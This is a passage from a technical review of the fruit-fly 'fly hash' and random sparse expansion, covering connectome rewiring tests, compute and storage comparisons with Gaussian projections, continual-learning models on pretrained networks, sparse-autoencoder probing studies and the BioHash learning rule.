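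The main control was degree-preserving rewiring. Suppose one Kenyon cell receives input from glomerulus A but not B, and another from B but not A. Swapping these inputs changes which glomeruli converge on each cell, but not how many inputs each cell has or how many cells each glomerulus reaches. Many such swaps produce a matrix with random pairings but the same counts as the real one. If the real matrix retrieves better than its rewired versions, then the specific combinations of glomeruli on each cell affect retrieval.

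The test items were the SIFT, GloVe and MNIST vectors of the 2017 study plus 10,000 simulated odour mixtures built from DoOR, a database of measured responses. A real mushroom body receives only about 50 inputs, so for the connectome tests Senge compressed each image or word to one number per glomerulus and assigned these numbers to glomeruli at random. Because this assignment is random, the image and word tests can show only whether the wiring's general statistics help. Testing whether the fly pairs the right glomeruli for smells requires the odour mixtures.

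Senge first repeated the 2017 experiments with random matrices. On MNIST with four active cells, the fly hash scored 3.1 times as high as four Gaussian projections, close to the original ratio of 2.8. The methods also ranked in the same order as in the original experiments on SIFT and odours, but on GloVe every method was near chance for short tags. The fly hash's lead shrank as tags grew longer, and on odours and GloVe the Gaussian method overtook it between 8 and 16 active cells.

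The absolute scores did not match those in the 2017 paper, partly because that paper gives no formula for its mean average precision. One convention averages only over the true neighbours that a search finds, so a search that returns one of four true neighbours, in first place, scores 1. Senge's version counts the three misses as zeros, which gives 0.25. The first convention reproduced the 2017 figure for Gaussian projections on MNIST (0.159 against 0.160) but not the figure for the fly hash (0.365 against 0.448).

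### Equal in what?

Which of two codes performs better can depend on what the comparison holds equal. The 2017 study compared k active cells with k Gaussian projections, which also equalizes the number of arithmetic operations if the fly hash has m = 20k cells.

With m = 10n cells, the size that gave the highest scores, the fly hash needs n² additions because each cell sums n/10 of the n inputs. Computing k Gaussian projections takes 2kn operations, so the fly hash does n/(2k) times as much arithmetic, or 98 times as much on MNIST with k = 4.

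The same amount of arithmetic allows n/2 Gaussian projections, or 392 on MNIST. When Senge used this many, the Gaussian method beat the fly hash on all four datasets, even with the fly hash at its best tag length. On versions of MNIST compressed to different sizes, Gaussian projections led at every size when both methods used equal arithmetic. When the methods instead had equal numbers of active units, the fly hash trailed at 8 dimensions, tied at 16 and led from 32 upwards.

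Senge concludes that the fly hash has an advantage per active cell but not per operation. This is right for the large network but too broad for the small one. At m = 20k, the fly hash and Gaussian projections use the same amount of arithmetic, and in Senge's replication the fly hash still performed better at short tag lengths. Competition among random units that need little computation therefore helps when very little compute is available, but with a lot of compute it is better to calculate a few hundred accurate projections and keep them all.

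Keeping all 392 real numbers makes a much longer tag than listing four winners, so a third comparison holds storage equal. There are about 2⁷² ways to choose 8 winners from the 1,886 Kenyon cells in the right hemisphere of MaleCNS, so a tag with 8 winners needs 72 bits. For the Gaussian codes, Senge kept only the sign of each projection, as SimHash does, so each projection takes one bit. The fly hash in this test used the real MaleCNS wiring, whose roughly 10,000 connections require as much arithmetic as 102 Gaussian projections of an odour. The scores are for finding an odour mixture's ten nearest neighbours.

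| Active cells (k) | Fly hash | Signs, k bits | Signs, equal storage | Signs, equal arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.197 | 0.019 | 0.264 (72 bits) | 0.305 (102 bits) |
| 16 | 0.288 | 0.069 | 0.340 (130 bits) | 0.305 (102 bits) |
| 32 | 0.353 | 0.151 | 0.394 (229 bits) | 0.305 (102 bits) |
| 64 | 0.396 | 0.249 | 0.436 (397 bits) | 0.305 (102 bits) |
| 92 | 0.406 | 0.296 | 0.454 (523 bits) | 0.305 (102 bits) |

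In every row, the fly hash does better per active unit but worse per stored bit. Per operation, it does worse with 8 or 16 active cells and better with 32 or more. The operation counts leave out finding the largest scores, a step only the fly hash needs, so the per-operation comparison is somewhat biased in its favor.

Which budget matters depends on the hardware and on how the code is used. On an ordinary processor, the main constraints are arithmetic and memory. Senge suggests that the number of active units may be the main constraint on neuromorphic chips, which imitate the sparse firing of neurons, but did not test this. The number of active units also matters to people who interpret a code one unit at a time, because they have to explain each active unit.

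### Real wiring against rewired wiring

The fly hash still outperformed Gaussian projections per active cell when real wiring replaced the random matrix. On MNIST with k = 4, it scored 2.2 to 2.9 times as high across the hemispheres. But it did slightly worse with the real wiring than with rewired versions of it. The table gives this difference for each hemisphere, as a median over the four datasets and six tag lengths of the 2017 protocol, and separately for a more detailed odour test with 5% of cells active.

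| Hemisphere | Kenyon cells | Inputs per cell | 2017 protocol | Odour test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaleCNS, right | 1,886 | 5.28 | −1.3% | −2.2% |
| MaleCNS, left | 1,865 | 5.30 | −1.0% | −0.9% |
| Hemibrain, right | 1,761 | 6.05 | −1.1% | −0.7% |
| FlyWire, right | 2,406 | 5.00 | −0.7% | −2.7% |
| FlyWire, left | 2,378 | 5.12 | −2.0% | −1.6% |
| BANC, right | 2,046 | 5.03 | −3.2% | −3.1% |
| BANC, left | 2,089 | 5.18 | −3.1% | −1.3% |

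Over all 168 combinations of hemisphere, dataset and tag length, the median difference was −1.6%, and the real wiring did worse in 134. In 59 combinations it scored below all 50 of its rewired versions. If the real matrix were just another random rewiring, we would expect this in about three combinations. The 168 results are not independent, because they reuse the same four animals and the same data.

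The odour deficit is less certain than its consistent sign suggests. Only two of the differences remained significant after correction for testing seven hemispheres. In the odour test, 28.7% of the DoOR entries were missing, and Senge set them to zero. When Senge estimated them instead, the difference for MaleCNS ranged from −0.7% to +0.6% and was no longer significant. The safest reading is that the fly's particular pairings don't help this kind of search, and that any harm is small.

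The real pairings do have structure, but the hash gains nothing from it. In six of the seven hemispheres, certain glomeruli shared more Kenyon cells than rewiring would produce, as Zheng and colleagues had found. The seventh, the hemibrain, showed the same pattern once Senge ignored single-synapse connections. Senge also tested the hash on recognising unfamiliar items and classifying digits, and the real pairings gave no advantage on either task.

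A different model gave a similar result. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) simulated a FlyWire mushroom body that learns to associate 60 odours with reward or punishment, one after another, and then tested its memory. The wiring diagram doesn't determine quantities such as how excitable each class of cell is, so Liu tried 200 settings of them. Degree-preserving rewiring of the Kenyon cells' inputs made no clear difference in 99% of the settings.

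Liu's work also exposes a weakness in the winner-take-all rule. Imaging data imply that α′/β′ Kenyon cells make up about 44% of the cells that respond to an odour, although they are only 18% of the population. When Liu let all the cells compete on equal terms, as the fly hash does, α′/β′ cells made up only 2% to 8% of the winners. Since Kenyon cell classes favour different glomeruli, a hash that activates the wrong mix of cells could miss a benefit of the real pairings. Senge's model has no cell classes and also leaves out firing rates, synapse strengths and all inhibition beyond the competition.

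### The cost of uneven fan-out

Rewiring preserves each glomerulus's fan-out, the number of Kenyon cells it reaches, so it can't test whether those numbers help retrieval. Fan-out is very uneven. In the right hemisphere of MaleCNS, DC1 reaches 473 Kenyon cells, while the average glomerulus reaches about 195. Senge therefore built random matrices with the same total number of connections, divided equally among the glomeruli. Averaged over datasets and tag lengths, this improved retrieval in all seven hemispheres, by 3.9% to 6.4%. Giving every Kenyon cell the same number of inputs worsened retrieval in all seven, by 1.1% to 4.2%.

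Equal fan-out probably helps because it gives every channel the same weight in the distance between two smells. If two smells differ by an amount u in a single channel, and that channel reaches c cells, the squared distance between their lists of scores is cu². A difference in DC1 therefore counts more than twice as much as the same difference in an average glomerulus. The benchmark defines true neighbours by ordinary distance, which weights all channels equally, so uneven fan-out distorts the distances the hash is supposed to preserve.

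In the 2017 construction, each cell picks six inputs at random. This already makes fan-out nearly even and performs about as well as Senge's evened matrices. A fly hash can therefore use a randomly drawn matrix, with no need for connectome data.

The uneven wiring in the fly doesn't look like an accident of development. Senge ranked the 49 glomeruli shared by all the datasets by fan-out, and the rankings of different animals had a median correlation of 0.86. Four animals are a small sample, and errors common to all the reconstructions could contribute to the agreement. But *Evolution of connectivity architecture in the Drosophila mushroom body* provides separate evidence from dye tracing in three species. *Drosophila sechellia* feeds on noni, a toxic fruit that gives off pungent acids. In this species, the acid-sensing glomerulus DL2d supplies 3.2% of Kenyon cell inputs, compared with 1.0%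 in *D. melanogaster* and 0.7% in *D. simulans*, which have broader diets. *D. simulans* is more closely related to *D. sechellia*, but its connection frequencies are more like those of *D. melanogaster*, so the frequencies follow diet rather than ancestry.

Uneven wiring may help flies learn about the odours that matter most. *Connectivity patterns that shape olfactory representation in a mushroom body network model* describes a model in which uneven connection frequencies let the mushroom body prioritise particular odours. The behavioural evidence is mixed. In the three-species study, flies learned best about odours whose glomeruli together had many connections to Kenyon cells, but those odours also tended to activate more glomeruli. *D. sechellia* also learned poorly about hexanoic acid, a noni odour that strongly activates the neurons feeding its well-connected DL2d glomerulus.

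Zheng and colleagues compare the food-responsive inputs to a fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. On this view, more of the mushroom body's cells handle food odours because a fly meets them often and needs to tell them apart. Senge's benchmark gives no extra weight to the odours a fly meets most, so it would not measure the benefit of those extra cells.

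## Random expansion on pretrained models: separable classes without selective units

The search experiments tested whether the fly hash keeps similar inputs together. A fly also has to sort odours into those to approach and those to avoid, which it does by fitting a linear readout to its Kenyon cells. Random expansion makes this sorting much easier, even though no single unit has to represent the category the readout detects.

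### Why expansion separates classes

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The smallest problem it can't solve is exclusive or (XOR). Its four points are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a point is positive if its coordinates have different signs. The two positive points add up to (0, 0), and so do the two negative ones, so the classifier's totals for each pair sum to zero whatever the weights. To classify every point correctly, both totals for one pair would have to be above the threshold and both totals for the other pair below it. Zero would then have to be both more and less than twice the threshold, which is impossible.

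Four units and a winner-take-all step with k = 1 remove the difficulty. Each unit's direction is one of the four points, and its score is the dot product of that direction with the input.

| Input | Label | Unit (1, 1) | Unit (1, −1) | Unit (−1, 1) | Unit (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | negative | **2** | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| (1, −1) | positive | 0 | **2** | −2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | positive | 0 | −2 | **2** | 0 |
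| (−1, −1) | negative | −2 | 0 | 0 | **2** |

Each point fires its own unit (in bold), so a readout that puts a positive weight on the two middle units and none on the others classifies all four points correctly. But no single unit represents "the signs differ". The unit (1, −1) fires on only one of the two positive points, so a probe that uses only this unit gets three of the four points right, for an accuracy of 0.75.

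Without the winner-take-all step, the expansion would not help a linear classifier here. The four scores are weighted sums of two numbers, so any weighted sum of the scores is also a weighted sum of those two numbers. The same is true of a linear expansion of any size.

Random directions usually work too, if there are enough of them. With m random directions around the circle, two neighbouring points share a winner with probability (m/2 + 1)/2ᵐ. The four points form four neighbouring pairs, so ten random units fail to separate XOR with probability at most 4 × 6/1,024, or 2.3%.

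Thomas Cover worked out the general case in 1965 by counting the ways to label N points and asking how many of those labellings a linear classifier can reproduce. For points in general position in n dimensions, and a threshold fixed at zero, the number is

C(N, n) = 2 [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose n−1) ]

out of 2ᴺ. An adjustable threshold counts as one more dimension. Four points in the plane therefore give 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16, and the two that are missing are XOR and its reverse. When N is exactly 2n, half of all labellings are separable. With many fewer points nearly all of them are, and with many more nearly none. A readout of 50 channels could thus reproduce half the possible labellings of 100 odours, and a readout of 2,000 cells could do the same for 4,000 odours. "General position" means roughly that the points don't crowd into a smaller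 subspace. Linear expansion fails this condition, since its outputs never leave an n-dimensional subspace. A nonlinear step such as winner-take-all lets the codes spread into the extra dimensions, though sparse codes meet the condition only approximately.

Cover's count concerns points the classifier has already seen. With enough units it can fit any labels, even random ones, so fitting them doesn't guarantee success on new examples. Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, studied inputs in noisy clusters and found that random expansion amplifies the noise, more so when the code is sparser. Weights fitted to the clusters did better. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity*, calculated the number of inputs per cell that spreads the code over the most dimensions. For Kenyon cells, this was close to the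 observed number. Sparse wiring can therefore beat dense wiring when the weights are fixed, but in their theory dense wiring did better once the weights could learn from labels.

*Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (Dasgupta and Tosh, 2020) gives a stronger guarantee. It proves that a linear readout of a random winner-take-all code can approximate any continuous function of the input if m is large enough. The reason is easiest to see when all inputs have the same length. A unit then wins only for inputs that point in nearly its own direction, so it covers a small patch of the input space. The readout assigns a value to each patch and outputs the sum of the values of the k patches that contain the input. Adding units makes the patches smaller and the approximation finer. The readout can therefore build a class of any shape from patches, much as it built the positive class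 of XOR from two units.

However, covering a space of many dimensions takes a very large number of patches. Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026), in *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, point out that the existing theory requires m to grow exponentially with the number of inputs, far beyond any practical size. Dasgupta and Tosh give a better bound for random directions drawn from the same region of space as the data. This bound does not depend on the number of input dimensions, and it allows k to be arbitrarily small.

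Asghari and colleagues tested practical sizes by training linear readouts on 73 classification tasks with between 8 and 120 input features. They compared codes that used random directions with codes whose directions were learned by gradient descent together with the readout, using the class labels. Both kept at most a tenth of their units active. Learning the directions raised accuracy by a median of 3.0 points at an expansion factor of 1 (as many units as inputs), 2.55 at 4, 1.0 at 16 and 0.13 at 256, where the gain was no longer statistically significant. The gain shrank in the same way on 48 regression tasks.

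Directions copied from randomly chosen training examples stayed 0.65 to 1.68 points behind learned directions at every size, despite the better theoretical bound. Asghari and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since a dataset has a limited number of distinct examples to copy.

The fly's expansion factor of 40 and the factor of 32 in Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs both fall in the range where learning adds a point or less to separability. But that range comes from tables of measurements with modest numbers of features, not from the activations of a large network. The learned codes also used labels, which an SAE doesn't see in training.

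### How close a random unit comes to a concept

Nothing in these results requires a unit to match a concept, and in a large network a random unit can't come close. Suppose a concept corresponds to a direction f in n dimensions, and a unit has a random direction w. The cosine of the angle between them follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The largest of m draws from a standard bell curve is about √(2 ln m), so the best of m random units has

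cosine ≈ √(2 ln m / n)

With Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions and 73,728 units, the formula gives 0.099. It overestimates somewhat for finite m, and the usual correction lowers the value to 0.09. The best unit is therefore 85° from the concept, and less than 1% of its squared length lies along it.

Adding units hardly raises the best cosine, because the number of units, m, appears only inside a logarithm. Doubling m raises the best cosine by about 0.003, and a cosine of 0.5 would require more than 10¹⁴⁰ units. Reducing the number of dimensions helps much more. With 2,000 random directions in 50 dimensions, matching the sizes of the fly's circuit, the best cosine with a given direction is nearly 0.5. The expansion factor is similar in the two cases, so it is a poor guide to how selective random units can be.

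A probe can still detect a weak alignment. In a hypothetical example, activation vectors have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in each of the 2,304 dimensions, and a concept moves the vector by 3 along f when it is present and by −3 when it is absent. A classifier that uses f is right 99.9% of the time, but the score of the best random unit moves by only ±0.27. With 320 winners among 73,728 units, a unit needs a score of about 2.63 to fire, so the best random unit fires on 0.92% of inputs with the concept and 0.19% of those without. The rates differ fivefold, but the unit fires so rarely that a probe on it classifies single inputs with an accuracy of only 0.504.

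Tests on text often pool a unit's activity over many words, which can raise a one-unit probe's score. Suppose each text has 100 words that either all carry the concept or all lack it, with independent noise in each word. The best random unit then fires at least once in about 60% of the texts with the concept and 17% of those without. A probe that uses only whether the unit fired is right 72% of the time. So a one-unit probing score well above chance, like those of SAEs with frozen random encoders, doesn't show that any unit points towards the concept.

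A linear readout that weights each unit by its cosine with f combines weak evidence from the 320 winners about whether the concept is present. Its accuracy on a single input is about 0.99, compared with 0.504 for the best single unit. The concept is therefore almost perfectly separable in this code, even though no unit is more than slightly selective for it.

Unlike the toy vectors, real activation vectors vary more in some directions than in others. A few directions can account for much of the variation, and random units respond mostly to those. If a small fraction p of the total variance lies along f, the score of the best of 73,728 random units correlates with the concept at roughly 4.3√p. Equal variance in every direction means p = 1/2,304, which gives 0.09 again. A concept that accounted for 1% of the variance would give about 0.4, so 0.09 isn't necessarily a ceiling for concepts in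 a real model. Random units could therefore look fairly selective for whatever dominates a network's activations while hardly responding to anything subtle.

### FlyModel: classes learned one after another

Neural networks that learn classes one at a time tend to overwrite what they learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies*, Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2021) attached a model of the mushroom body to pretrained networks to test whether the fly's design avoids this problem.

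The FlyModel takes its inputs from the second-to-last layer of a frozen image network. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, that network is ResNet18, which supplies 512 features per image. A sparse binary random matrix expands these to 20,000 units, each the sum of 64 features, and winner-take-all keeps 200 of them. For MNIST-20, which combines ten handwritten digits with ten types of clothing, a small network trained on Japanese characters supplies 84 features, which the model expands to 3,200 units with 160 winners. Both expansion factors are close to the fly's.

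Training changes only the readout weights. Each example strengthens the connections from the units it activates to the output for its class, and leaves all other connections unchanged. Over time, the weights for a class approach a multiple of the average code of its examples. The model makes a single pass through the data, one class at a time, without storing old examples.

After learning all 20 classes of MNIST-20, the FlyModel had an accuracy of 0.75. This was at least 0.19 higher than each of three established continual learning methods and 0.11 lower than a network trained on all the classes mixed together. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 0.41, at least 0.15 higher than the other methods and 0.13 lower than the network trained on mixed classes. On MNIST-20, the FlyModel's accuracy on a pair of classes fell by an average of 0.07 from when it had learned them to the end of training, compared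 with 0.24 to 0.42 for the established methods.

Shen and colleagues then removed the winner-take-all step while keeping the expansion. On MNIST-20, two versions with sparse codes had an average accuracy of 0.64, while two with dense codes averaged 0.07, barely above chance (0.05). This gap is stronger evidence about forgetting than about separability. Dense codes let new classes overwrite old ones, but removing winner-take-all also makes the expansion linear, apart from rescaling, and the ablation doesn't show how much of the loss came from each. The learning rule also mattered. With sparse codes but an ordinary logistic-regression readout, accuracy was 0.54 on MNIST-20 and 0.21 on CIFAR-100.

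Shen and colleagues also prove a result about separability that covers arbitrary labels. Suppose the inputs are a set of prototypes, and the cosine between any two of them is at most ξ. Two prototypes then share at most a fraction f(ξ) of their active units, and for dense Gaussian weights this fraction is roughly

f(ξ) ≈ (k/m)^(1−ξ)

The average code of each class is enough to build a perfect linear classifier if every class contains fewer than 1/f(ξ) prototypes. With 5% of units active and ξ = 0.3, two prototypes share about 12% of their units, so a class can contain up to eight prototypes. With 1% active, the overlap falls to 4% and the limit rises to 25.

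The guarantee does not depend on which prototypes belong to which class. It would still hold, with the same random units, if one shuffled the prototypes into meaningless groups of the same size. Good classification from such a code is therefore no evidence that the units are related to the classes.

### Fly-CL: a random layer on large pretrained networks

*Fly-CL* (Zou, Zang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to stronger networks and replaced the readout. Most of its experiments used ViT-B/16, an image transformer that produces 768 features, or ResNet-50, a convolutional network that produces 2,048. Fly-CL leaves these networks frozen. It multiplies their features by a random matrix with 10,000 rows, each with 300 nonzero Gaussian weights, and keeps the 3,000 outputs with the largest magnitude.

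The expansion factor is therefore 13 for ViT-B/16 and 5 for ResNet-50, and 30% of the units are active, compared with about 5% in the fly. Unlike the fly, Fly-CL ranks outputs by magnitude, so it keeps strongly negative ones. Reversing the sign of an input then reverses the sign of its whole code. A linear readout therefore can't separate XOR, however many units the code has, because XOR gives one label to an input and its negative and the opposite label to another such pair. This hardly matters in practice, since natural images don't come in pairs with opposite features, but it shows that Fly-CL's nonlinearity is gentler than the fly's. For normally distributed outputs, the top 30% by magnitude retain 78% of the total squared length, whereas the top 5% by value retain 22%.

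The readout is ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. If h is the code of an image and y marks its class, the method keeps two running totals over all images, G for the products hhᵀ and S for the products hyᵀ, and computes the readout's weights as

C = (G + λI)⁻¹ S

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Sums don't depend on the order of their terms. For a given λ, learning the classes in sequence leads to the same weights as learning them all at once, so the readout forgets nothing. This makes Fly-CL a better test of separability than the FlyModel, where forgetting and separability affected the same score.

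Zou and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100, on photographs of 200 bird species (CUB-200-2011), and on 50 classes from VTAB, a mixture of visual tasks. The classes arrived in five or ten batches. The table gives the accuracy on all classes seen so far, averaged over the batches. The last row uses the vision part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text.

| Frozen network | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200-2011 | VTAB |
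|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.61% | 80.25% | 94.00% |
| ViT-B/16 | 93.89% | 93.84% | 96.54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.06% | 94.68% | 97.45% |

After the last batch, when the test covered every class, Fly-CL on ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 89.85% of CIFAR-100 images and 89.97% of the bird images. The closest competitor was RanPAC, an earlier method that also uses a random expansion, but with dense weights and a ReLU in place of top-k. RanPAC also adapts the pretrained network to the first batch of classes. Its average accuracy on ViT-B/16 was 94.21%, 92.67% and 94.16% on the three datasets, so Fly-CL was slightly behind on the first and ahead on the other two. Once the features were available, Fly-CL needed 5.4 seconds of training per batch on CIFAR-100, while RanPAC needed 84.

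Zou and colleagues also varied the number of units on the bird photographs, using ViT-B/16.

| Units | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion factor | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 13 | 26 |
| Accuracy | 90.87% | 91.97% | 92.93% | 93.84% | 93.90% |
| Memory | 2.8 GB | 2.8 GB | 3.0 GB | 4.6 GB | 9.3 GB |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 units removed about a third of the errors, and going on to 20,000 made almost no difference. Zou and colleagues give k = 3,000 as the setting for all their experiments. If they used it here, the codes with 1,000 and 2,000 units kept every value and were therefore linear, and the nonlinear expansion gained about two points over a linear readout.

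In either case, most of the accuracy comes from the pretrained network. Replacing ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16 raised accuracy on the birds by nearly 14 points, while using twenty times as many random units raised it by 3. The scaling of pixel values in the input images made as much difference as the expansion. With ViT-B/16, accuracy on the birds was 90.68% under one common scaling and 93.84% under another.

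Zou and colleagues removed Fly-CL's projection, ridge regression and image scaling one at a time, and accuracy fell noticeably each time on all three datasets. They did not remove top-k in these tests, but they varied k and found that accuracy barely changed over a broad range and fell when k was too small. They suggest that a small k discards information and a large one lets noise through. Their mathematical argument for top-k shows only that it does limited harm if a few outputs carry most of the signal. The random expansion seems to have modestly improved separability, but Fly-CL doesn't show that sparseness contributed to the improvement.

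*FlyPrompt* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate small module, or expert, for each stage of a stream of images. It chooses the expert for each new image using a random expansion to 10,000 units, with dense weights and a ReLU. Adding this router raised final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 83.75% to 86.76% with one version of ViT-B/16, and from 68.66% to 80.39% with another. The stages are arbitrary groupings of classes, so no unit could have been meaningfully selective for a stage, yet a linear readout of the units could separate the stages.

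Random units may work less well when the new images differ greatly from those in pretraining. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection*, argue that few random directions then fall in the relevant part of the feature space. Adding many more makes their outputs nearly redundant, and the matrix inversion in ridge regression becomes numerically unstable. They instead generate random units in blocks and keep a block only if it reduces the remaining error on the first batch of classes, so the weights are still random but their selection depends on the data. Fly-CL's own results under such shifts show no obvious weakness relative to its rivals. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because image classifiers mislabel them, it averaged 67.98% and RanPAC 67.28%.

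### Trained units against raw activations

If random units can improve a linear readout, trained ones might improve it more. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE units help to detect concepts in language models. It used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, grammatical sentences or basketball players. Most experiments used Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of Gemma-2-2B, with published SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million units.

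For each task, they encoded the activation vector at the last word with an SAE and ran sparse probing by fitting logistic regression to 16 or 128 SAE units. The competing probes applied logistic regression and four other standard methods to the raw activation vector. They compared the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

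Someone who tries enough SAEs will find one that wins on the test data by luck. To prevent this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method for each task on validation data and only then looked at the test result. They did this both with and without SAE probes among the options. SAE probes had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower when they were included.

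Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes brought no average improvement when they reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the training labels. They tested these conditions because a probe that uses a few meaningful units should be less sensitive to poor data than one that uses thousands of raw activations. When they trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on another, for instance by translating the prompts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

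One apparent success of the SAE probes depended on a weak baseline. When both kinds of probe saw only the last word, SAE probes beat probes on raw activations in 2.2% of tasks. That rate rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes alone could use each unit's highest activity anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues then let the raw-activation probes use the whole text too, through a learned weighting of the words, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

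These results and Fly-CL's don't show that random units serve a classifier better than trained ones, because neither study tested the same readout on both a random code and a trained one. Fly-CL's readout uses all 10,000 units, of which 3,000 are active for each image, and has to distinguish up to 200 classes. The SAE probes used at most 128 units, while the methods they were compared with could use the entire activation vector. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes improved as they used more units, and also when the SAE itself had more units active. They mention work by Gallifant and colleagues in which probes on all of an SAE's units beat probes on raw activations, though the latter were given only a single word.

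The tests on language models establish that the concepts were already mostly separable in the raw vector. Logistic regression could find them there without any sparse code, so a better set of units could add little. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features, if known, might give a probe only a mild advantage.

Some trained units were far more selective than expected from chance alignment. In an SAE with 131,000 units, a single unit recognised places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. Another detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French, because the unit was selective for something narrower than its label suggested. It responded to the English words and hardly at all to the same phrase in other languages.

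Selectivity was useful in one case where the labels were wrong. Many labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are doubtful, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained several probes on the original labels and tested them on the sentences where the vote differed. A single unit that fires on ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than a probe with 128 units, which agreed more often than logistic regression on the raw vector. A probe with many weights can learn to reproduce mistakes in its training labels more easily than a single unit can. However, the researchers could also find mislabelled sentences by looking at where logistic regression disagreed with the labels.

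A single trained unit can also score well by coincidence. For headlines published during the Obama administration, the best single unit had an AUC of 0.782. According to its automatic description, it fires on strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation.

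## Fly codes with learned weights

Asghari and colleagues used class labels to learn their directions and tested only separability. Other researchers have trained the fly hash's weights without labels, as SAEs are trained, and then repeated the search experiments to see whether the codes preserve similarity better. Some worked with text, where each weight corresponds to a word, so a person can read a cell's weights directly.

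### The BioHash learning rule

Ryali, Hopfield and colleagues (2020) introduced BioHash in *Bio-Inspired Hashing for Unsupervised Similarity Search*. BioHash keeps the winner-take-all step but learns its weights from the data. Training starts from random weights and processes one input x at a time.

1. Each unit computes its score, w·x, where w is the unit's row of the weight matrix.
2. The unit with the highest score wins. The others keep their weights.
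3. The winner's weights change from w to w + ε(x − (w·x)w), where ε is a small step size.
4. The same steps repeat for every input, over several passes through the data, while ε shrinks towards zero.

After training the weights stay fixed, and the k highest-scoring units form the code, as in the fly hash.

Suppose w = (1, 0), x = (0.6, 0.8) and ε = 0.1. The score is 0.6, so the bracket in step 3 is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), and the new weights are (1, 0.08). The weight vector has turned about 5° towards an input that was 53° away, and its length has hardly changed. If w were (2, 0), the bracket would be (−1.8, 0.8), which would shorten the vector as well as turn it. The subtracted term pushes the length of every winner's weight vector towards 1, so a unit can't win more often just by having larger weights.

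The rule is local, meaning that a weight changes according to its own value, its own input and its unit's score, with no decoder or error signal from elsewhere in the network. An SAE's encoder learns whatever helps the decoder rebuild the input, whereas a BioHash unit drifts towards the average direction of the inputs for which it outscores the other units. Ryali and colleagues point out that this amounts to spherical k-means, a standard method for clustering vectors by direction. (Their full rule can also push a lower-ranked unit away from the input, but they switched this off for BioHash.) Units end up concentrated where the data are dense and absent where there are no data, while random directions don't depend on the data.

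### BioHash against the random fly hash

Ryali and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, GloVe word vectors, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They tested CIFAR-10 both as raw pixels and as features from VGG16, a pretrained image network. For images, a search result counted as correct if it had the same class label as the query, so a random ranking would score about 10%. For words, the correct results were the nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. The table gives mean average precision in percent.

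| Data | Weights | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST pixels | random | 18.9 | 20.0 | 24.2 | 26.3 | 32.3 |
| | learned | 44.4 | 49.3 | 53.4 | 54.9 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10 pixels | random | 14.6 | 16.5 | 18.0 | 19.3 | 21.4 |
| | learned | 20.5 | 21.6 | 22.6 | 23.4 | 24.0 |
| CIFAR-10 features | random | 25.7 | 33.0 | 39.5 | 44.4 | 50.9 |
| | learned | 57.3 | 59.7 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 64.6 |
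| GloVe | random | 15.1 | 17.1 | 24.6 | 34.1 | 51.0 |
| | learned | 38.1 | 54.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 | 84.1 |

Learning helped in every case, most with short codes. Senge found that the random fly hash did worse than SimHash per stored bit, and learning removed this weakness. With two winners among 40 units, a BioHash tag for a digit takes 12 bits and scores 44.4%, while a 64-bit SimHash scores 32.3%. Training on MNIST took only two to five seconds on one graphics processor.

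On the photographs at k = 16, learning the projection weights added 4 points on raw pixels. Replacing the pixels with pretrained features added 25 points with the weights still random, and doing both added 44. Pretrained features therefore improved the random hash more than learned weights did, but learning the weights still helped on those features. This matters for SAEs because they also take their input from a pretrained network.

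However, these scores don't isolate the effect of learning, because the two hashes also differed in size. Ryali and colleagues gave the random hash ten units per input, as in the 2017 experiments, or 7,840 units for MNIST. For BioHash they fixed the share of active units at 5% on MNIST, a value they had tuned on validation images, so its size grew with k from 40 units to 640. Even the largest BioHash therefore had fewer units than the 784 pixels and was not an expansion. The two hashes were closest in size on GloVe at k = 32, where BioHash had 3,200 units and the random hash had 3,000. BioHash scored 33 points higher there, so learning clearly accounts for much of the difference on word vectors.

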